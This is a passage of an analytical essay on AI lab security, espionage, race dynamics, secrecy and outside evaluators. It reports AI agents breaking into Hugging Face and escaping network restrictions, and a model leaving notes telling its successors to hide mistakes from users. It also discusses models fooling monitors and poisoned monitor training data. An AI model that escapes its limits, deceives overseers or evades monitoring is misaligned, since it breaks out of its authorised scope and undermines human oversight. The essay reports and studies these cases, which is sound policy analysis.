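| Only people of Chinese origin who set it off | about 23 | 3 | 7 |

In this example, a person of Chinese origin is six times as likely to be a spy as anyone else, an assumption that favours screening by origin. Even so, more than 99 in 100 people flagged by origin alone are innocent, because spies are so rare. About one in 21 people flagged by the behavioural alarm is a spy. With five times as many false alarms, the figure would be about one in 101, which is still better than screening by origin.

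Combining the two raises the rate to about one in eight, but the combined rule catches only three of the ten spies because it excludes every alarm outside the group. A lab could investigate all the alarms and start with those for people of Chinese origin, which on these numbers would save some time. But a foreign service would then have a good reason to recruit someone else. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee who sold information about critics of Saudi Arabia to the kingdom, was an American citizen, and the woman who approached the Google engineer in a New York gym had picked a man who grew up in California.

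The atomic bomb project shows the same weakness. In 1940 American army intelligence advised against employing either Szilard or Fermi on secret work. A firm rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but it would also have kept out Fermi and much of the talent that built the bomb, and it would have let Hall in. US law also generally bars employers from choosing staff by national origin, although there is an exception for jobs that require a security clearance.

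A lab can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a discreet check. Spending an hour reviewing an innocent person's download records does little harm, while refusing that person a job does a great deal. Monitoring also continues after hiring, which suits cases like those of Hall and Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who began copying files about three years after he joined. Aviv Nahum told Mint that companies traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust whatever that person does, so they can miss a threat that develops later. His company sells software for finding such threats, but the two cases support him.

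RAND's nationality rule applies to specific insights, not to all of a lab's employees. If only fifty people need a particular recipe, a lab could restrict that recipe and keep its foreign researchers on other work. The rule would still hold back their careers if the restricted projects were the ones that led to promotion.

Behavioural rules can discriminate by origin without mentioning it. An alarm that counts trips to high-risk countries will go off whenever a researcher visits her parents in Shanghai. If such trips raise the false-alarm rate in the Chinese-origin group from 1 percent to 5 percent, about 100 of the 180 innocent people flagged will come from that group, which is a fifth of the staff. Labs can avoid much of this by letting people register family visits in advance and excluding those trips. They can also count how many people of each origin are flagged, to check whether a rule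 about conduct is singling out one group.

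## Whether secrecy protects a lead, and whether a lead buys safety

A lab may make theft less likely by isolating its weights, vetting its staff and dividing up its research, but these measures also slow its work. The lead argument holds only if the lab still ends up further ahead than it would have been without them, and uses the extra months for safety. Whether it ends up further ahead depends largely on the size of its initial lead. It is harder to test whether the lab would use the time well, and mathematical models of such races give conflicting results.

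### A lead after the slowdown

A small model, with numbers made up for illustration, shows the trade-off. A leading lab needs *T* more months to build some decisive AI system, and a rival working alone would get there *L* months later. Security slows the leader by a share *s*, so it needs *T*/(1 − *s*) months instead. With probability *p* the rival steals enough to cut the lead to *r* months. The expected lead is then

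(1 − *p*)(*T* + *L* − *T*/(1 − *s*)) + *pr*.

Suppose the leader is two years from its goal (*T* = 24), the rival is a year behind (*L* = 12), and a theft would leave a lead of one month (*r* = 1). Without a lockdown, the chance of theft is 80 percent and the expected lead is 3.2 months. If a lockdown halves the chance of theft and slows the leader by 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 6 months. But if the rival is only four months behind, the same lockdown lowers the expected lead from 1.6 months to 1.2.

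A lockdown that slows the leader by 10 percent sets it back about 2.7 months over two years, whether or not anyone tries to steal anything. A lab with a year's lead can absorb that delay, but a lab with a four-month lead loses two thirds of its lead. On these numbers, the lockdown saves as much lead time as it uses up if the rival is five months behind, and a larger slowdown raises that threshold quickly.

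| Slowdown | Delay to the leader | How far behind the rival must be for the lockdown to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 10% | 2.7 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 30% | 10.3 months | 16.4 months |

Nobody has measured how much security slows a lab's work, and Aschenbrenner's 10 percent was an example rather than an estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to reduce productivity more when they protect insights than when they protect weights, because protecting what people know restricts more of their daily work than protecting a file does. Securing its research might therefore slow a lab enough to shorten its lead, even if securing its weights would lengthen it.

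The average can also mislead. In the example with a one-year lead, the lab has a 20 percent chance of keeping all 12 months without the lockdown and a 60 percent chance of keeping 9.3 months with it. If the necessary safety work takes six months, the lockdown triples the chance of having enough time, although the average lead doesn't double. If the rival starts four months behind, the lab won't have six months either way.

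The model treats theft as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and it leaves out whether the thief has the chips to use what it took. Its biggest omission is proliferation, which gives a lab a reason to guard its weights even if it has no lead worth protecting.

### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that model.

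That test is lenient. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those runs. When it required a higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, in April 2026, five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The margins of error on the two scores overlap substantially, so the lenient test may treat the models as level.

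Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models may also score too well on public benchmarks, because their developers can tune them to the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because people often run open models through outside providers, which may make them perform worse.

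None of these figures is purely a gap between the United States and China, because Google and OpenAI have also released open models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The comparison is still a useful rough guide because the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026 were Chinese. But it covers only models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have a much better one that it hasn't released.

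The figures also measure the gap that remains after any copying that has already happened, whereas *L* in the model above is how far behind the rival would be if it stole nothing. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, they would be further behind without it, and stopping it would be worth more than we would infer from a four-month gap. Securing the weights wouldn't stop distillation, though.

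These figures can partly test a prediction Aschenbrenner made in *Situational Awareness*. He noted that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected "far more divergence" within a couple of years between labs, between countries, and between open and closed models. Epoch AI's earlier estimate put the average gap between open and closed models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has barely widened. He could reply that he warned this would happen if the secrets leaked. But the gap would be the same if rivals had worked out the methods themselves, and a lockdown would do little to prevent that.

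### Methods that rivals find for themselves

Secrecy protects a training method only until a rival discovers it independently. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of doing so each month. Even if nothing leaks, the method has a 53 percent chance of still being secret after six months and a 28 percent chance after a year. On average, it stays secret for ten months. If the monthly chance of discovery is 20 percent, the average falls to five months.

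A lab may speed up this process by selling its products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice. OpenAI previewed its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from customers. But anyone could see from o1 that longer reasoning gave better answers, so rivals knew what to work on. DeepSeek released R1 the following January. The American agencies claim that DeepSeek also distilled American models, so it is hard to say how much DeepSeek discovered independently. Either way, a rival had a comparable product only about four months after the o1 preview, even though OpenAI had hidden the details.

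Secrecy should work better for a training trick that leaves no trace in the finished model, or for the knowledge that an expensive approach fails. Delaying a rival is also most valuable in these cases, because the rival can't tell from the product what it is missing. A lab that wanted to limit its own slowdown could put its strictest controls on a few such findings and accept that rivals will soon discover many of the others.

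### What a lead does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of Bostrom's worry about close races. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take effort, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Each team values winning safely at 1 and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

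Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can just beat it by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ on average, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ/*e*.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so disaster follows 70 percent of the time. Doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.6, which supports the premise that a lead improves safety, but halving the enmity has the same effect.

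However, this result assumes much of what is needed to establish the lead premise. The leader in the model can use its lead only for safety, which isn't true of a real company. The lead in the model is also the gap to the second-placed team, wherever that team is. If OpenAI's closest competitor is Anthropic, keeping secrets from China doesn't widen that gap.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals can raise the risk. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both, because teams that discover they are nearly equal give up most of their precautions. If neither team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero. But if the enmity and the range of capabilities are both half as large, the risk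 is higher when each team knows only its own capability (56 percent) than when each knows both (42 percent).

This matters for a lockdown because a spy can steal a lab's methods and also report on its progress. Stolen methods narrow the lead, and if the lab discovers the spy, both governments learn from the report how close the race is. Between bitter enemies, hiding progress might therefore reduce the risk even if it protected no useful method. Armstrong and colleagues add that such secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

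In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number *m*, the race's *decisiveness*, to set how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and 88 percent when *m* is 20.

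When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so it usually takes more care. Luck also affects whether open or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, open knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. It might be high if progress comes mostly from adding computing power in predictable ways, and low if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. The models therefore don't show whether hiding progress in AI makes the world safer.

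Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous, partly because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Six months of alignment work protects a leader less if a competitor is running risky tests.

A larger lead might make the laggard more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so keeping it behind makes everyone safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from that work that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. This is a problem for the national argument, because if governments come to see competition over superintelligence as a struggle for survival, enmity will rise, and a lead may then be less useful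 for safety.

A government can learn that it has a large lead and keep racing, as the United States did during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how bad information can feed a race. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. That lead gave them ample room to slow down, but by 1965 they had over a thousand missiles. The comparison with AI is loose, since the Americans were building more of a weapon they already had.

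### The Manhattan trap

A successful lockdown could also provoke an attack. Supporters of a race believe that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, a state that is falling behind has reason to stop the leader by force before the leader builds superintelligence, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

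The leader's rivals may therefore keep up if their spies can get in, but may attack if the spies are kept out. The measures that keep spies out could also make an attack easier, because they tend to concentrate the work in a few places.

Katzke and Futerman see three possible ways out, none of them good:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
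- The leader might hide how close it is. That would be hard, because a rival can watch its construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- The rival might think it can still win. But it will only think so if the race is close, and then the leader has no time to spare for safety.

So on their account, the comfortable lead that is supposed to improve safety is also the most likely to provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

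Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a lead would leave enough time to keep the system under control. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or step in, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The argument for racing therefore depends on a very fast jump in capability, and control methods that worked before the jump might fail after it. A year's lead would help only if the leader stopped before the jump and used the year to prepare.

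Supporters of a race can reply that they would also prefer everyone to hold back, but that China is unlikely to agree or keep its word. The second-best outcome, in their view, is for the United States to win. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why this reply is strong. Suppose the American government estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own.

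They answer that this choice depends on distrust, which governments can reduce. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, even quite imperfect ways for governments to check on each other could be enough.

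This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. A government confident that it can control what it builds may value winning alone at more than 10. It would then race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back, and the situation would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the winner is to lose control. This is a difficulty for writers like Aschenbrenner, who take that danger seriously and still want their side to win, because they need the lead to make control much more likely, which is the premise in question.

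The espionage dilemma is less strict than it first looks, because a lockdown could reduce theft without ending it, and an attack on American data centres would risk war with a nuclear power. Moreover, Katzke and Futerman are arguing against a race to superintelligence, and a lab could guard its existing models without joining one. Guarding them might even give the lab something to bargain with, since *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in return.

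### What the labs did in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in another training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a broader pause on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

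These pauses are evidence against the claim that a close race leaves no room for safety. OpenAI paused when it had no comfortable lead, and Anthropic released two new Claude models in September while OpenAI was dealing with these problems. Fear of another public incident, or of regulators, may have mattered more to OpenAI than how close its rivals were.

But the August pauses lasted weeks, and they followed incidents that the companies could hardly ignore. Fixing a faulty test environment is much easier to justify to investors than stopping for six months because a model might be dangerous in ways nobody has yet seen. The argument that a lead buys safety is mostly about the longer pause, and the events of 2026 don't show that any lab would pause that long for that reason.

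Anthropic's policy more directly supports the premise that a lead improves safety, because the company now says its willingness to pause depends on being ahead. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be another American company, though, and a lockdown against Chinese spies would not put Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI. A national lead would allow a long pause only if the American labs agreed to stop together or the government made them.

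## What secrecy costs safety research and outside oversight

A lead helps only if the lab can do good safety research and notice when it goes wrong. Strict security makes both harder, because it keeps researchers away from the newest models and leaves a small group to judge whether those models are safe. A lab can limit the damage by publishing its safety findings and giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give evaluators access in autumn 2026, though on very different terms.

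### Safety research under guard

Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts how a new model will behave, so much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available. Researchers train it in different ways, search for requests that make it misbehave, and test whether it can fool a second AI system that monitors it. An older model is a poor substitute because it may not show the behaviour that worries them. But a lab in lockdown guards its newest model most closely.

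Waiting for approval slows this work. If an experiment takes two days and getting permission takes another, a researcher will run a third fewer experiments. The same one-day wait adds only about 3 percent to a training run that lasts a month. Delays therefore most affect research that depends on many quick tests, each prompted by the last. A lot of safety work is done this way, but people who make models more capable run many short experiments too.

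Limits on exporting data are a particular problem for *interpretability* research, which studies the calculations inside a model. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word the model reads, a full record for one word takes up two megabytes. Exporting that record would take 21 minutes at the limit RAND suggests for a one-terabyte model at SL4, about 1,600 bytes a second. A researcher would therefore have to do her analysis inside the protected network. Under the draft SL5 standard, she would have to get her code tested and signed whenever she wanted to try something new.

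Compartmentalising information delays safety research in a different way. A safety researcher studying why a model lies may need to see how another team trained it, but the lab may consider that training method its most valuable secret. She also has fewer colleagues to criticise her ideas and sees fewer of their results. If the lab doesn't trust its newest model, she can't use it freely as an assistant, which holds her back more as models get better at research.

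Nobody has measured these delays. If security slowed safety and capability research equally, the safety work would be as far along when the lab finished a dangerous system as it would have been without the security, though rivals might have caught up by then. The harm is greater if safety research slows more than capability research. In the earlier example of a lab with a one-year lead, a successful lockdown left 9.3 months of that lead. If security slowed safety research by 30 percent, six months of work would take 8.6 months and still fit. At 40 percent it would take ten months, which is too long.

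Poor security can also ruin safety research. If a lab uses one AI system to monitor another, an attacker could corrupt the monitor's training data so that it ignores certain behaviour, and the lab would go on trusting it. Some delay to safety research is therefore worth accepting for better security. A lab can reduce the delay by approving routine safety tests in advance, putting good analysis tools inside the protected network, and giving safety researchers access to several compartments. RAND's ISL5 benchmark rules out such access for the most sensitive compartments.

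### A few dozen people to judge

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, objects to secrecy more broadly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to automate research, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then work on making the systems trustworthy and checking whether they are. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that this group believes is safe.

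He worries most about failures that lead a system to hide that it has failed. A lab may get no second chance with those, so someone has to notice the problem early. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 2 percent chance of spotting a subtle flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 45 percent with thirty reviewers and more than 99 percent with three hundred. The same calculation favoured small circles as a defence against spies, because a smaller group is less likely to include a traitor. That smaller group is also more likely to miss the flaw. Real reviewers aren't independent, though. Thirty colleagues who share assumptions would do worse than 45 percent, and outsiders with poor access might each have far less than a 2 percent chance.

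Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal test results and a *safety case*, a written argument for why their systems won't cause serious harm. Employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers could query the models that a company uses internally, with the company monitoring them. He doesn't want labs to give away their weights.

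That last proposal fits badly with the higher security levels. If ten thousand researchers shared one copy of a terabyte model behind RAND's SL4 limit, each would get about 2,300 words a day. That is enough for a few questions but not for a serious study of how the model reasons. The lab would also have ten thousand more accounts to check for distillation.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from Stalin. This is a good argument against a lockdown that fails to keep spies out. If a lockdown did keep them out, China would learn something new from published test results, though much less than it would from a training recipe. Other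 American labs probably do less spying than states, so they might learn more from such disclosures than China would.

### What tests before release miss

Outside tests of finished products would not solve Kokotajlo's problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, so a dangerous model could do harm before any customer sees it. The evaluation nonprofit METR had made a similar point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before release is standard for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can be dangerous while still inside the company.

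In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Such a test also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers everything its models do internally, and the risk depends on that monitoring as well as on the model.

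A lab under lockdown might keep its best model for internal use, so customers and academics could not test it. If the lab also restricted what staff could publish or say, outsiders could no longer check how capable the model was, whether the lab had followed its own safety policy, or how often things had gone wrong. The number of incidents is already in dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lockdown would make that allegation much harder to test.

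### Whistleblowers

In RAND's insight levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "whistleblower reporting and protection" at ISL2, among the measures against insider threats. This placement makes sense because an employee who trusts the official channel has less reason to go to a journalist. At ISL4 they add reviews of publications and media contact, as well as rules for social media. An ISL4 lab would have both kinds of measure, so its employees would keep the official channel but have few alternatives if it failed.

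Other ISL4 measures make leaking riskier. Someone collecting evidence of a cover-up may open unfamiliar files and talk to outsiders, as a spy would, and monitoring software can't detect motive. The benchmark also includes *canary traps*, in which the lab plants false information to identify whoever passes it on. A journalist who received a leaked document from such a lab couldn't be sure it was genuine.

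Kokotajlo expects a secret project to bring in the president early, partly to protect itself against whistleblowers. If the company has already asked the president for help keeping dangerous technology away from China, he writes, the president's first thought about a whistleblower will be "Traitor!" If the project were classified, the government could also prosecute people who went public.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protections for a government-run project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). They include a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, and a surrogate who speaks for employees to keep their names secret.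 She also suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which would help researchers who have seen a worrying sign but can't yet prove that it is dangerous.

### Publishing findings and keeping methods

A lab could answer much of this objection by publishing its safety results and keeping its capability methods secret. Kokotajlo proposes something close to this, and he thinks a safety case contains little that would help a rival go faster.

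But the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. If labs had kept reinforcement learning from human feedback secret as a capability method, for example, they would have held back one of the field's main alignment techniques. Evaluators face the same difficulty. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, cites a person familiar with such negotiations who says labs' intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. An evaluator checking whether a model would reveal a harmful plan in its written reasoning may need to know how the lab rewarded that reasoning during training, which a competitor would also like to know.

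Labs can usually publish what a model did more easily than why it did it. A lab can say that a model deceived its testers in one run out of fifty without describing the training recipe. Explaining why the model did so may require the recipe, and other researchers need that explanation to fix the problem in their own models. Some findings are also dangerous in themselves, such as a reliable way around a safeguard. The lab also usually decides what counts as a method, and it has an interest in defining the term broadly, which lets it withhold more.

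### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab can still show outsiders material it can't publish if they agree to keep it secret. In a 2025 report, Apollo Research recommends sharing information about internal use with government agencies and staff who have security clearances. A cleared evaluator could review such material and warn officials about it, but might go to prison for warning the public. Citizenship rules would also exclude many of the best safety researchers.

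In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the labs with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that also promised outside assessment.

Anthropic acted first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The terms below come from CNA; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026); Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026); and two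 UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed questions about whether models try to undermine their controls |
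| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| What stays off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |

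Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI isn't allowed to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's other assessments are narrow too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

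Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. That doesn't prove that OpenAI fired him for helping them, but evaluators who depend on a few approved contacts can lose a lot when one leaves.

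Anthropic's terms are much better for METR, but METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Independence is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

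Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, though, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Neither company is known to operate at the top security levels, so nobody has yet tried to combine this sort of access with that level of security.

Sharing secrets with a few evaluators seems to add little risk of a leak. If one person in a thousand would pass secrets to a foreign state, as assumed earlier, adding six evaluators to the fifty people who know a recipe raises the chance of a leak from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. Labs could vet the evaluators as thoroughly as their own staff, but the risk would be much harder to manage with inspectors from a rival country.

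### A warning inside an ISL5 lab

In RAND's fictional story, Dr. Chen, a data specialist, is checking text that will help train her lab's next model. She finds that the current model has left notes telling its successors to hide their mistakes from users. In a similar real case, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving such instructions during training, and chose to publish the finding. At an ISL5 lab, Chen's discovery might not even reach everyone inside who needs it.

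A researcher with a safety warning can tell her manager and the other people in her compartment, say, twelve of them. The team training the next model is in a different compartment, so she can't warn it directly, and the administrators who pass on her message may not see the technical details. The system works if the lab's leaders take the warning seriously and order the other team to stop.

Suppose they decide that the notes are harmless. Chen can use the whistleblower channel that the lab has kept since ISL2, but it won't help much if it leads back to the same leaders. A surrogate could speak for her, though with only twelve possible sources, her managers could probably guess who had complained. If the channel leads to an outside official, that official needs the right clearance and enough technical knowledge to see why the notes matter. Telling a friend or a reporter would break the lab's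 rules and might be a crime.

Embedded evaluators would improve her chances, depending on their terms. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, she could talk to them as she would to a colleague, and they could publish a finding about the notes without the lab's permission. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, she might not be on the list of authorised staff, and Boise State Public Radio reports that the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't. They could still find the notes if the model and the period fell within their agreed scope. Under either arrangement, an ISL5 lab would have to exempt the evaluators from its limit of one top compartment per person, or they might never see Chen's part of the project.

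The lab could also set up a reporting system that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes compulsory reports to a project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Chen's discovery would trigger an immediate report only if someone had thought to put "leaves instructions for its successors" on the list. Otherwise it would wait for the next scheduled report, and her managers would decide whether to include it.

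## Telling information security from securitization

A lab at the top security levels restricts whom its researchers may see, where they may travel and what they may say. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that arguments for such restrictions securitize AI. Supporters can reply that every serious company guards its secrets, and that calling their arguments securitization doesn't refute them. Each side may be right about different measures, so it makes sense to define securitization and then examine each measure separately.

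### What counts as securitization

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars named after the peace research institute where they worked. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), their definition has four parts:

- Someone, usually a person or group with authority, claims that an urgent threat endangers survival.
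- The claim names a *referent object*, the thing under threat, which might be a state, a nation, an economy or the climate.
- An audience accepts the claim. It may be the public or a small circle of officials.
- This acceptance legitimises measures outside the normal rules.

The 1998 book calls these "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-IR's *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). If the audience isn't persuaded, the attempt is only a *securitizing move*.

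Buzan and his colleagues treat the claim as a *speech act*, words that change something by being spoken, like "I do" at a wedding. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism does, but governments handle them through ordinary policy. Terrorism became a reason to suspend civil rights and go to war because leaders presented it as a threat to survival and enough people agreed.

An issue can move between being non-political, political and securitized. Lab security was non-political when only the companies cared about it. It became political when legislatures started to debate and regulate it. It would be securitized if a government cited the threat of Chinese superintelligence to justify setting aside the rules that normally limit what it can do to the labs and their staff.

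Securitization theory is about how people come to accept exceptional measures, so we can't use it to judge whether the threat is real. Even if Chinese spies are inside every frontier lab, officials may still use that fact to justify powers they don't need.

### Managing a danger without an emergency

A government can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, calls one way of doing this *riskification*. It leads to long-term precautions against the conditions that make harm possible, whereas securitization deals with a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy about to attack. Corry developed the idea by looking at climate change, which has no enemy to defeat.

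A lab securitizes theft if it says that China is trying to steal its models and that normal rules must therefore be set aside. It riskifies theft if it says that copies of a dangerous model on badly protected machines make many kinds of harm possible, and then reduces the number of copies. It might buy the same equipment in both cases.

Floyd's *Symposium introduction* opens a debate among five scholars about the ethics of emergency measures. Paul Roe, one of the five, uses burglary to show that security can work in several ways. The police can imprison the burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or the town can give young people something better to do. The AI equivalent of imprisonment would be sabotaging China's projects, as Harris and Harris suggest, and it is the only one of the three approaches that tries to remove the enemy's ability to threaten. The other equivalents would be securing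 the model weights and reaching an agreement that makes theft less attractive.

Routine precautions can still be oppressive. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar in the same debate, cites a resolution that the UN Security Council passed 17 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Those changes were meant to be permanent, and later resolutions added duties such as keeping biometric databases. De Londras worries that a moral test designed for emergencies will miss measures like these, and Floyd accepts the point. A lockdown introduced gradually, as a series of routine precautions, could escape scrutiny too.

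### Four questions for any measure

The theory suggests four questions to ask about a security measure:

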